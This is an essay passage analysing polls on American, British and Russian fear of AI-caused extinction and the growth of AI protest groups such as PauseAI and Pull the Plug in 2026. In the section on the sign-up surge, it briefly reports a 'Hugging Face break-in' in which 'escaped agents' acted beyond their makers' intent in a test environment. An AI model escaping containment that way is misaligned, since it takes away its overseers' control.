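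Regulatory advantage as an explanation applies to executives. It does little to explain the motives of a junior engineer at Google, who would gain almost nothing from it, and even less to explain those of Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Prestige could lead far more people to fear AI, because if AI could end the world, the people who understand it are very important. But if prestige were the main reason for the fear, AI researchers should be more pessimistic than everyone else, and they are more optimistic. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 percent of people who work with AI took a favourable view of its long-term impact, compared with 10 percent of the public. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found a wider gap, 56 percent to 17 percent.

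Prestige fits better with another pattern in the surveys, that many optimists and pessimists alike expect AI to be momentous. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, optimists often thought that things might go extremely badly, and pessimists often thought that things might go extremely well. Professional pride may encourage researchers to believe that AI will be momentous, but it gives them no reason to expect a bad outcome rather than a good one. It also cannot explain the 267 anonymous signatures on the letter, nearly a quarter of the total on the first day, since nobody can admire an unnamed signer.

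Money could bias researchers on both sides. Alignment researchers often depend on donors who think AI might cause a catastrophe, and researchers who change their minds may have to find other work. People who build AI products earn far more if the public and governments stay calm. In Field's table, safety researchers are the least likely to call the risks overstated and people in industry the most likely, which is what we would expect if money biased both groups. But people also choose jobs that fit their opinions, and that would produce the same pattern. Interests can also bias the people who run surveys. AE Studio, which likes to work on neglected approaches to alignment, concluded from its survey that these approaches deserve more support.

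MATS could test whether a paid position in AI safety makes people more worried about AI or whether they were already worried. More than 2,000 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked their applicants, so some who just missed a place must be nearly identical to some who just got one. MATS could ask both groups how worried they were when they applied, and ask again two years later.

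## The general public and which groups fear extinction from AI

Many members of the public first consider extinction from AI when a pollster asks about it, and they have a few seconds to answer, whereas AI researchers and effective altruists have usually thought about it already. In the autumn of 2026, between a third and nearly three-quarters of American adults seemed to fear it, depending on the question.

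### Two questions, three weeks apart

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Three weeks later, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos published a poll in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in three weeks.

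The wording probably explains most of the gap. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance could reasonably be very concerned about it and still not call the risk high. An AI could also threaten human survival without causing extinction. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may not have been thinking of a runaway AI, since 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent more about AI agents acting by themselves.

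The headline figures also cover different ranges of answers. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the very concerned (38 percent) with the somewhat concerned (35 percent), while the 33 percent in the ABC poll includes only people who chose the strongest answer. If we compare only the strongest answers, the gap shrinks from 40 points to five.

Survey answers also depend on the time period asked about. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but its question gave no time limit. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults that month and estimated that 9 percent of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50.

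Rethink Priorities thought "How concerned are you?" was a poor question because respondents could take it to mean how likely an event was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt. It therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72 percent said a little or not at all. When respondents had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

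In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Taken literally, that answer makes them more pessimistic than most leaders of AI safety organisations, whose median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this century was 25 percent. Some presumably meant it, but others may have disliked AI, or the companies that make it, and picked the harshest answer available. Polls like these are more useful for comparing groups, or for tracking changes in the answers to one question, than for estimating how many people really expect AI to destroy humanity.

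### Fear fell before it rose

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). In November, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were (YouGov). By the end of 2024, the share was 36 percent in a survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly identical wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

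AI systems improved a great deal in those 20 months, so progress in AI does not automatically alarm the public. People may have got used to chatbots, or the warnings of early 2023 may have dropped out of the news.

Fear then grew again. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent of 1,770 adults in an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 44 percent in 2023, when the question was worded slightly differently. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

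Overall opinions of AI barely changed during 2026, despite the July breach at Hugging Face and the resignations and warnings of September. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. People may have seen these events as confirming what they already thought, or most may not have followed them.

### Who is more worried?

American pollsters report political party more often than any other trait. In another poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development, not extinction (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). The table lists this poll with the others.

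| Source and date | Answer | Left-leaning respondents | Right-leaning respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters |
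| Blaze Media, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% of Harris voters | 17% of Trump voters |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters of Democrats | About half of Republicans |

The party gap is new. In a 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The difference was partly due to many more Democrats choosing climate change. Since then, President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has proposed banning the development of superintelligence. When people cannot judge a danger for themselves, many probably adopt the views of politicians they trust. Liberals may also be less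 confident that the current government would step in.

Younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that younger people were also more likely to see some chance of extinction. Britain looks similar, at least in general attitudes. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,055 British adults in June for *AI: the growing UK pushback*. They found that Generation Z used AI more regularly than older people but were more likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits.

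In Russia, by contrast, older people are more likely than younger people to consider fear of AI justified. In a November 2026 survey of 1,800 adults, 49 percent of those under 30 and 68 percent of those over 60 thought it justified to fear that AI would escape human control (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026)). Being young therefore does not by itself make people fear AI. What young people read, how they use AI and how they see their prospects probably matter more, and these differ between countries.

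Women are more negative about AI than men in most surveys. Opinium polled 2,000 people in Britain in April for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Among women, 44 percent disagreed that AI was positive for humanity and 18 percent agreed, while men were much more evenly divided.

But people can have a low opinion of AI without believing that it will become superintelligent. In Rethink Priorities' survey, women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI research but less likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people. Men were slightly more likely to name AI as the most likely cause of extinction. This may help explain why the organised communities attracted so many men. The arguments on LessWrong and in *Superintelligence* start from a machine that outthinks humanity, and a woman who objects to AI because of what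 it is doing to schools or jobs might find little there that addresses her concerns.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological studies and tools, tried to predict people's overall concern about AI from several of their traits. The statistical model explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern, so those traits predicted concern only a little better than guessing the average would. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than a negligible effect, and both effects were modest. Political views made no significant difference overall, which fits the period before the party gap opened better than the polls of 2026. The concern score combined 16 different worries, so it is only a rough guide to who fears extinction.

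The worried public therefore looks quite different from effective altruists and rationalists, who are mostly secular men with degrees. Like them, though, the worried public is more often young and, recently, on the left.

People who have worked in technology also seem to worry about extinction about as much as the public does. In a YouGov survey about whether *any* technology would end the human race, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41 percent of all adults. Rationalists are heavily concentrated in computing, but that may have more to do with who reads long essays on a website founded by people interested in AI than with whether programmers are generally more afraid.

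People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry more about extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the figure was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 percent overall. This favours the content-based account, since someone who has watched a chatbot write a program may find it easier to imagine a more dangerous system.

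But heavy users are less pessimistic about AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. People who use AI a lot may expect it to be both useful and dangerous, as many AI researchers do. The surveys are three years apart, though, and the frequent users of 2023 were an unusual group of early adopters.

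### Fear for jobs and fear for humanity

If the crisis-reaction account is right, people who could lose their jobs to AI should be more likely to fear that it will end humanity. To test this properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people about extinction, their jobs' exposure to AI, recent losses of income and trust in institutions, and then compare people of the same age, education and party who differ only in exposure. No pollster seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence is weaker and mixed.

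In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. This does not show that one fear caused the other, since some people might be pessimistic about every question. Expecting other people to lose their jobs is also different from losing your own.

Fear for one's own job can explain only part of the fear of extinction. In the late 2024 survey, 72 percent of respondents were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, so at most 28 percent were. Since 36 percent were concerned about the end of the human race, at least 8 percent of adults, or more than a fifth of those who feared extinction, were not afraid for their own jobs. The true share is probably much larger, because it is unlikely that everyone who feared for their job also feared extinction.

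Newer figures allow only a rough version of the same calculation because they come from different surveys. Annenberg found in February and March 2026 that 29 percent of adults worried about losing work or hours to AI. If that still held in September, at least 44 of the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival did not worry about their own jobs. Nearly all of the 33 percent who saw a high risk in the ABC poll could be among the 29 percent, so the calculation shows almost nothing about them.

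In the Annenberg survey, people aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to worry about their own work (44 percent, against 29 percent of people under 30), but people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm the country. Nearly three-quarters of people over 65 were not working and only 8 percent worried about a job, yet 30 percent expected a negative effect.

Party differences fit the crisis account. Thirty-five percent of Democrats worried about their work, compared with 21 percent of Republicans, and Democrats are also more likely to see a high risk of extinction. Democrats' jobs may be more at risk, since they are more often graduates and chatbots particularly threaten office work. But Democrats may also worry more about jobs because the people they listen to say more alarming things about AI.

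In Britain, fear about AI's effect on jobs extends well beyond the people at risk. The Policy Institute at King's College London found that 69 percent of the public worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. The figure was almost the same for workers and university students, and 63 percent among employers, who might save money by replacing staff. Worry this evenly spread probably reflects a shared opinion about where the economy is going more than fear of personal loss.

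British students fit the crisis account particularly poorly. Forty-three percent thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24 percent of the public, yet students were also the group most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34 percent, against 22 percent of the public). If a threat to their position made people dread AI in general, students should show it, because they are about to enter the job market. Perhaps they expect the disruption but think they will be among those who can use AI to their advantage.

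Distrust of institutions may explain fear of extinction from AI better than job loss does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a survey that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues conducted in June 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Richer respondents were both more optimistic about AI and more likely to trust existing institutions, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. This concern seems to reflect an existing distrust of institutions. However, the survey measured concern about AI's effects generally rather than fear of extinction, and the report does not separate the effect of income from that of trust.

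Distrust of the AI industry might make some people more afraid of AI, but it can also make people less afraid if they doubt the industry's warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among the most prominent people warning about extinction. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought executives who gave such warnings sincerely believed them, but 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful (Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*).

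The Annenberg survey interviewed the same 1,241 people in the winter and again in the summer of 2026. If a survey like this asked about both extinction and lost work in each round, researchers could see whether people whose hours fell between interviews became more afraid of extinction than similar people whose hours did not. That would come much closer to testing the crisis account than any single poll can.

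### People who expect the world to end anyway

Some people believe the world will end soon, whatever they think of AI. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans, and about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers had developed their measure of such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, and they registered their analysis of the survey in advance. The samples included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

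The measure has five dimensions:

- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it
- how far God or other supernatural forces will cause it
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will be good or bad

Billet and colleagues asked people about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

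This is good evidence that what people do about a danger depends on what they believe about it. If people were merely unsettled and looking for a story of doom, it should not matter much who or what they thought would cause it. The Millerites would have scored high on believing that the end was near and that God would cause it, and their behaviour fits the finding. They prepared for the end and tried to warn others, but had no reason to try to prevent it. A movement that wants governments to slow AI down can recruit only people who think humans can still change the outcome.

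The study is less useful for explaining who fears AI. AI falls within technological risk, but that category is wide enough that someone could be thinking of cyberattacks instead. UBC Psychology calls the links strong but gives no effect sizes. *End of world beliefs* describes them as "uniquely predictive", which normally means that they remain after allowing for other measured traits, but such links can still be small.

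Billet and colleagues also measured everything at one time, so their data can't show what causes what. Someone who reads a lot about climate change may conclude that humans are ending the world, in which case her view of the risk produces the apocalyptic belief. Or an anxious temperament may produce both. An experiment could separate these possibilities by having some participants read about a human-made end and others about a divine one, although a short text may have very little effect, as Field found with AI researchers.

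Most Americans fear some causes of human extinction and not others, so the third who expect the end do not by themselves confirm Landau-Taylor's idea of a standing demand for apocalypse. YouGov's 2023 poll asked about nine possible causes, including nuclear weapons, an act of God, an asteroid and an alien invasion. Only one in ten respondents was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, though that is a high bar because few people can take an alien invasion seriously. Another 17 percent were not concerned about any, and the rest, nearly three-quarters, were concerned about some but not others.

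### Why so few of the worried join

In ABC's poll, a third of American adults said there was a high risk of extinction from AI, which would be more than 80 million people nationally. Even if only one in a hundred of them joined a group, it would have about 800,000 members, eight times the 100,000 that CND reached in the 1980s. No organisation working on AI risk comes close to that.

People can believe in a danger without giving it much thought. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. So at least three in four of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. This makes sense if they gave the answer that seemed right when asked but usually think about other issues, such as prices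 and healthcare. It would be strange if they expected extinction soon with any confidence.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gives some evidence against another possibility, that worried people keep quiet because they think they are alone. The median respondent guessed that 13 percent of Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, more than the actual 9 percent.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that the message itself is the problem. They tested messages about different risks from AI on 1,063 people, and published the results in November 2025. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons:

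- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a takeover by AI.

They also point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the well-known open letters and summits of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Parents could imagine that happening to their own children.

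Avoidance of death cannot be the whole explanation, because the campaigns against nuclear weapons also warned of mass death and drew enormous crowds. Trippenbach and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that nuclear war was not abstract to people in 1983, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it means that the obstacle is the lack of a precedent, not the subject of extinction. It also suggests that the message could start to work if AI caused a harm that people could picture on a larger scale.

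A more serious doubt is how much a test of average reactions can show about joining, since movements recruit from a small minority. If one person in a thousand responded to the extinction argument by changing careers, a sample of 1,063 would contain about one such person, whose answers would barely affect the average. A message about jobs could please far more people and still recruit fewer activists. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to hear about extinction and act on it. The average reaction is what matters most in a petition or an election, but it may matter very little for a movement of a few thousand committed people.

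The message test also measures reactions to a text, not later behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in learning which themes persuade people, which would give them reason to be accurate. But they ran the test before the events of 2026, while extinction was still a remote subject for most people.

Feeling powerless may also stop people from joining. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who talked to the Associated Press about its poll, said his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. Pollsters ask about both fears, and Theusch felt unable to act on them. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. People like him may also never have met a member of a group or,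 like some non-joiners near Three Mile Island, may not know that one exists.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that talking to well-informed people in their own communities influenced voters most. This supports the network account. Newspapers and polls have carried the idea of extinction from AI to nearly everyone, but few people have a neighbour who acts on it, so most have an opinion but don't know anyone they could join.

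The public's priorities can change quickly. The Argument's director of political data compared AI with abortion. For years polls showed that most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they didn't show how much the issue would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court ended that right. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would matter to voters in the same way only after a crisis. If so, a crisis could have a large effect by making people act on a fear they had already reported to pollsters.

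## The protest groups and the surge of sign-ups in 2026

The main protest groups against advanced AI all formed in 2023 or later. Before then, people outside universities and the technology industry who feared extinction from AI had almost nothing to join. Four groups called most of the marches of 2026, and many of the marchers came because of concerns other than extinction.

### Four groups and their founders

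PauseAI is the oldest of the protest groups. Joep Meindertsma started it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces its name to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is concerned with dangerous technologies and is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI wants a worldwide pause in work on the most advanced AI systems until people know how to build them safely, and it does not allow its volunteers to break the law.

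Its leaders resemble the people who answer surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. The Guardian interviewed two others for an October 2026 report, which Formosa Deportiva reposted. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, is a Cambridge-educated mathematician who worked as a deep learning engineer. Joseph Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch.

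Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Stop AI wants the government to immediately shut down the development of AI that is smarter than people.

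Reichstadter was an experienced protester. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), he went on hunger strike over climate change in April 2022, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He had worried about powerful AI since college, but the fear became concrete when ChatGPT appeared. Wynd Kaufmyn, another member, had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. In August 2026 she went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

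Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. In September 2025 he copied Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic by holding his own outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet joined him, and *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025) reports that both had trained in AI. The group's one demand, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), is that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others do.

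Pull the Plug is the newest group and the least concerned with extinction. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They launched it in Britain in January 2026. It asks for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot would decide how companies may develop AI. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres and damage to public services among its complaints. By October the group had about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

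Membership of these groups is loose. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Both groups said he had never been a member. A person can therefore spend two years on a group's server without the group counting them as a member. People can also fill in a sign-up form and never attend anything. No group has published the age, sex or occupation of its members, except for the rough age range that Pull the Plug gave.

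### Counting the marchers

The early protests were tiny. Elmore said in 2024 that this was because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). In summer 2025, a PauseAI protest in London still drew only a few dozen people.

London and San Francisco had several marches each in 2026. PauseAI organised the first London march with Pull the Plug and others, and it went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI's British branch marched again on 21 November (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*; ETV Bharat, *One Of The Most Pressing Issues*, 2026). Two weeks later Pull the Plug led a "March Against the Machines" to Downing Street. According to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Amnesty International,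 Black Lives Matter UK and the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, supported the march.

Stop the AI Race called the San Francisco marches. The first, on 21 March, passed Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the turnout in the "dozens". If that means fewer than a hundred, Trazzi's own figure was about twice as large. Counts vary most for the July march. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* repeats a number from the San Francisco Chronicle, and Sloan, who walked in the march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Stop AI march*. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered a September protest beside a technology conference. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* carried an AFP report on a November protest, held a few days before the American and Chinese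 presidents were to meet.

| Date in 2026 | City | Organisers' count | Counts in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI: more than 300. Pull the Plug: 500 over the whole day | Transformer: 300 at its peak |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Trazzi: nearly 200 | Republic World: dozens |
| 11 July | San Francisco | | Hindustan Times: over 200. Financial Express: about 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | | Torrez: about two dozen |
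| 14 November | San Francisco | | Enikos: about 150 |
| 21 November | London | | Yeni Şafak: hundreds. ETV Bharat: roughly 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | | A News: hundreds |

Reporters rarely explain how they counted, and some press figures may have come from organisers. Even by the highest figure, the biggest march was about a hundredth the size of the crowds that CND brought to Trafalgar Square.

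London's turnout may have tripled between February and November, while San Francisco's peaked on 11 July, about ten days before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. San Francisco's September protest drew a few dozen people at most, partly because it was on a Thursday morning and the others were on Saturdays. But it took place the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that people all over the world had read, and it targeted the two companies he had accused. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters and then marched to Anthropic's offices.

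### The week of Coxon's resignation

Sign-ups followed a different pattern from turnout. PauseAI told the Guardian that about 100 people a week were volunteering after the Hugging Face break-in, twice as many as before. In the week in September when Coxon resigned, 681 people volunteered.

So the usual rate was about 50 volunteers a week, and nearly 14 times as many people signed up in the week of Coxon's resignation. If the higher rate after the break-in held for the seven weeks or so until the resignation, the break-in produced some 350 extra volunteers, compared with about 580 extra in one week from the resignation.

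This doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the content-based account, in which people join in proportion to what they have learned. In the break-in, AI systems did something their makers had not intended, and nobody could dismiss it as speculation, whereas Coxon mostly offered a judgement that other people had been publishing for years. But most of the public had never heard of Hugging Face, and a technical report about a test environment may have meant little to them until an insider explained its significance. Specialists learned very little from his resignation, but other people learned that someone who had worked on these systems was frightened enough to leave, which is also evidence, though weaker.

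The figures also can't rule out the network account, because PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week. Miller, who handed out leaflets outside a London underground station, called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done". Recruiters were on the streets when people were most willing to talk to them, and the sign-up figures don't show how many people came through a leaflet, a friend or a search engine. The figures are also the organisation's own and cover only three points in time. Nobody has published the figures for October or November, which would show whether the new rate lasted.

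### Similar warnings that fewer people heard

Several people had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post on X with earlier ones. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in two days. Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", got more than 100 million views within days.

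Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and concludes that the argument was probably not what made the difference.

Leike, however, complained about a company's priorities, whereas Coxon said that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Guardian. Senior colleagues also backed Coxon at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

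Geoffrey Hinton is a better comparison. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and was far better known than Coxon. His warning made news around the world, but no senators responded to it within two days, as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders did to Coxon's. Neither the message nor the messenger's standing can explain that difference, so much of it must come from when people heard the warning or how it spread.

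Views are a poor measure of belief. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so 100 million views come from fewer than 100 million people, many of whom scrolled past. PauseAI gained about one volunteer for every 150,000 views. Other groups presumably gained some too, but very few viewers became members.

### Four explanations of the surge

Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who spoke to the Guardian, fits Walsh's idea of a suddenly imposed grievance. She had never taken direct action, but after reading about the escaped agents and then about Coxon over the summer, she joined Pull the Plug and filmed two other members unfurling a banner at a London dinner for the technology industry. She said she wanted to show people they "don't have to feel powerless". The companies were still racing, and President Trump had said he wanted them to police themselves, so campaigners had a specific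 policy to oppose, as the residents near Three Mile Island did.

Gradually accumulating evidence would explain her account just as well, because she describes alarm that rose over a summer rather than in a single day. By September the public had heard about the break-in and about more than a thousand AI company employees asking for help to slow down, which made Coxon's warning more believable than Sharma's had been in February. Accumulation doesn't easily explain why the jump to 681 was so abrupt, though people often worry for months before something prompts them to act.

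Lichtenberg thinks the surge is best explained by anger about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Polls show that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of people in one survey worried about their electricity rates, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict construction. Hinton and Leike had spoken out before opinion shifted, and Sharma just as it was beginning to. People who already resented the AI industry would have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

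If resentment were enough, though, PauseAI's sign-ups should have risen in the spring, but they stayed at about 50 a week until July. Anger at data centres also gives people a reason to join other groups. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, the supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, grew from 400 to 4,000. No resignation in May or June seems to have been as dramatic as Coxon's. One in those months, after opinion had turned and before the break-in, would have helped to separate the effect of resentment from that of evidence.

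An *availability cascade* would explain the surge without any change in the audience. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Someone who can't judge a risk herself may sensibly treat other people's alarm as evidence, but if those people were also copying, their alarm is much weaker evidence than it seems. A cascade can start from something trivial, such as which accounts happened to share a post in its first hour, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether he was right.

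Worry spread by a cascade should fade when people start talking about something else, while people who had learned something should mostly stay worried. The London march of 21 November, ten weeks after the resignation, was probably the largest yet, which is evidence against a pure cascade. But the San Francisco march drew 150 people in November, down from 200 to 400 in July, which fits a cascade better. Neither march shows what became of the 681. PauseAI could provide better evidence than any crowd count by publishing how many of them were still active after six months, alongside the same figure for people who volunteered in an ordinary week in June.

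### Newcomers and founders

Reporters' descriptions suggest that the marchers of late 2026 were more varied than those of the spring. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the San Francisco crowd in March as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* mentions former technology workers and researchers in that crowd. By July the Chronicle found university students and longtime residents of the city as well as AI professionals, though one of the students was a MATS fellow and so already part of the AI safety community.

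The organiser seems to matter at least as much as the date. In February, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together, a reporter met picture-book illustrators who said AI was stealing their work, a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, and a graduate in computational intelligence who feared extinction. Many people mentioned data centres and water. Those the reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the big AI story that week, had not followed it.

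The two London marches at the end of the year were two weeks apart. Yeni Şafak quoted three men at PauseAI's march, aged 24, 33 and 60, all of whom talked about human extinction or loss of control. ETV Bharat quoted two people at Pull the Plug's march, a bookkeeper who was angry about jobs, farmland and water, and a campaigner who saw AI as an example of corporate power. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but anyone worried about extinction had to tick "Other". The marchers appear to have chosen between the groups based on what each one said, as the content-based account predicts, though a few quotations chosen by reporters are weak evidence for this.

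People also joined through existing networks. Joining an AI march takes little extra effort for a climate activist who already goes to meetings every week. Some Pull the Plug members came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one member of Emma's cell used to glue herself to roads. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) gave its supporters links to both Pull the Plug and PauseAI in March. In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners of a protest on 20 October, including Stop the AI Race, the union National Nurses United, Women's March and the young climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI that day.

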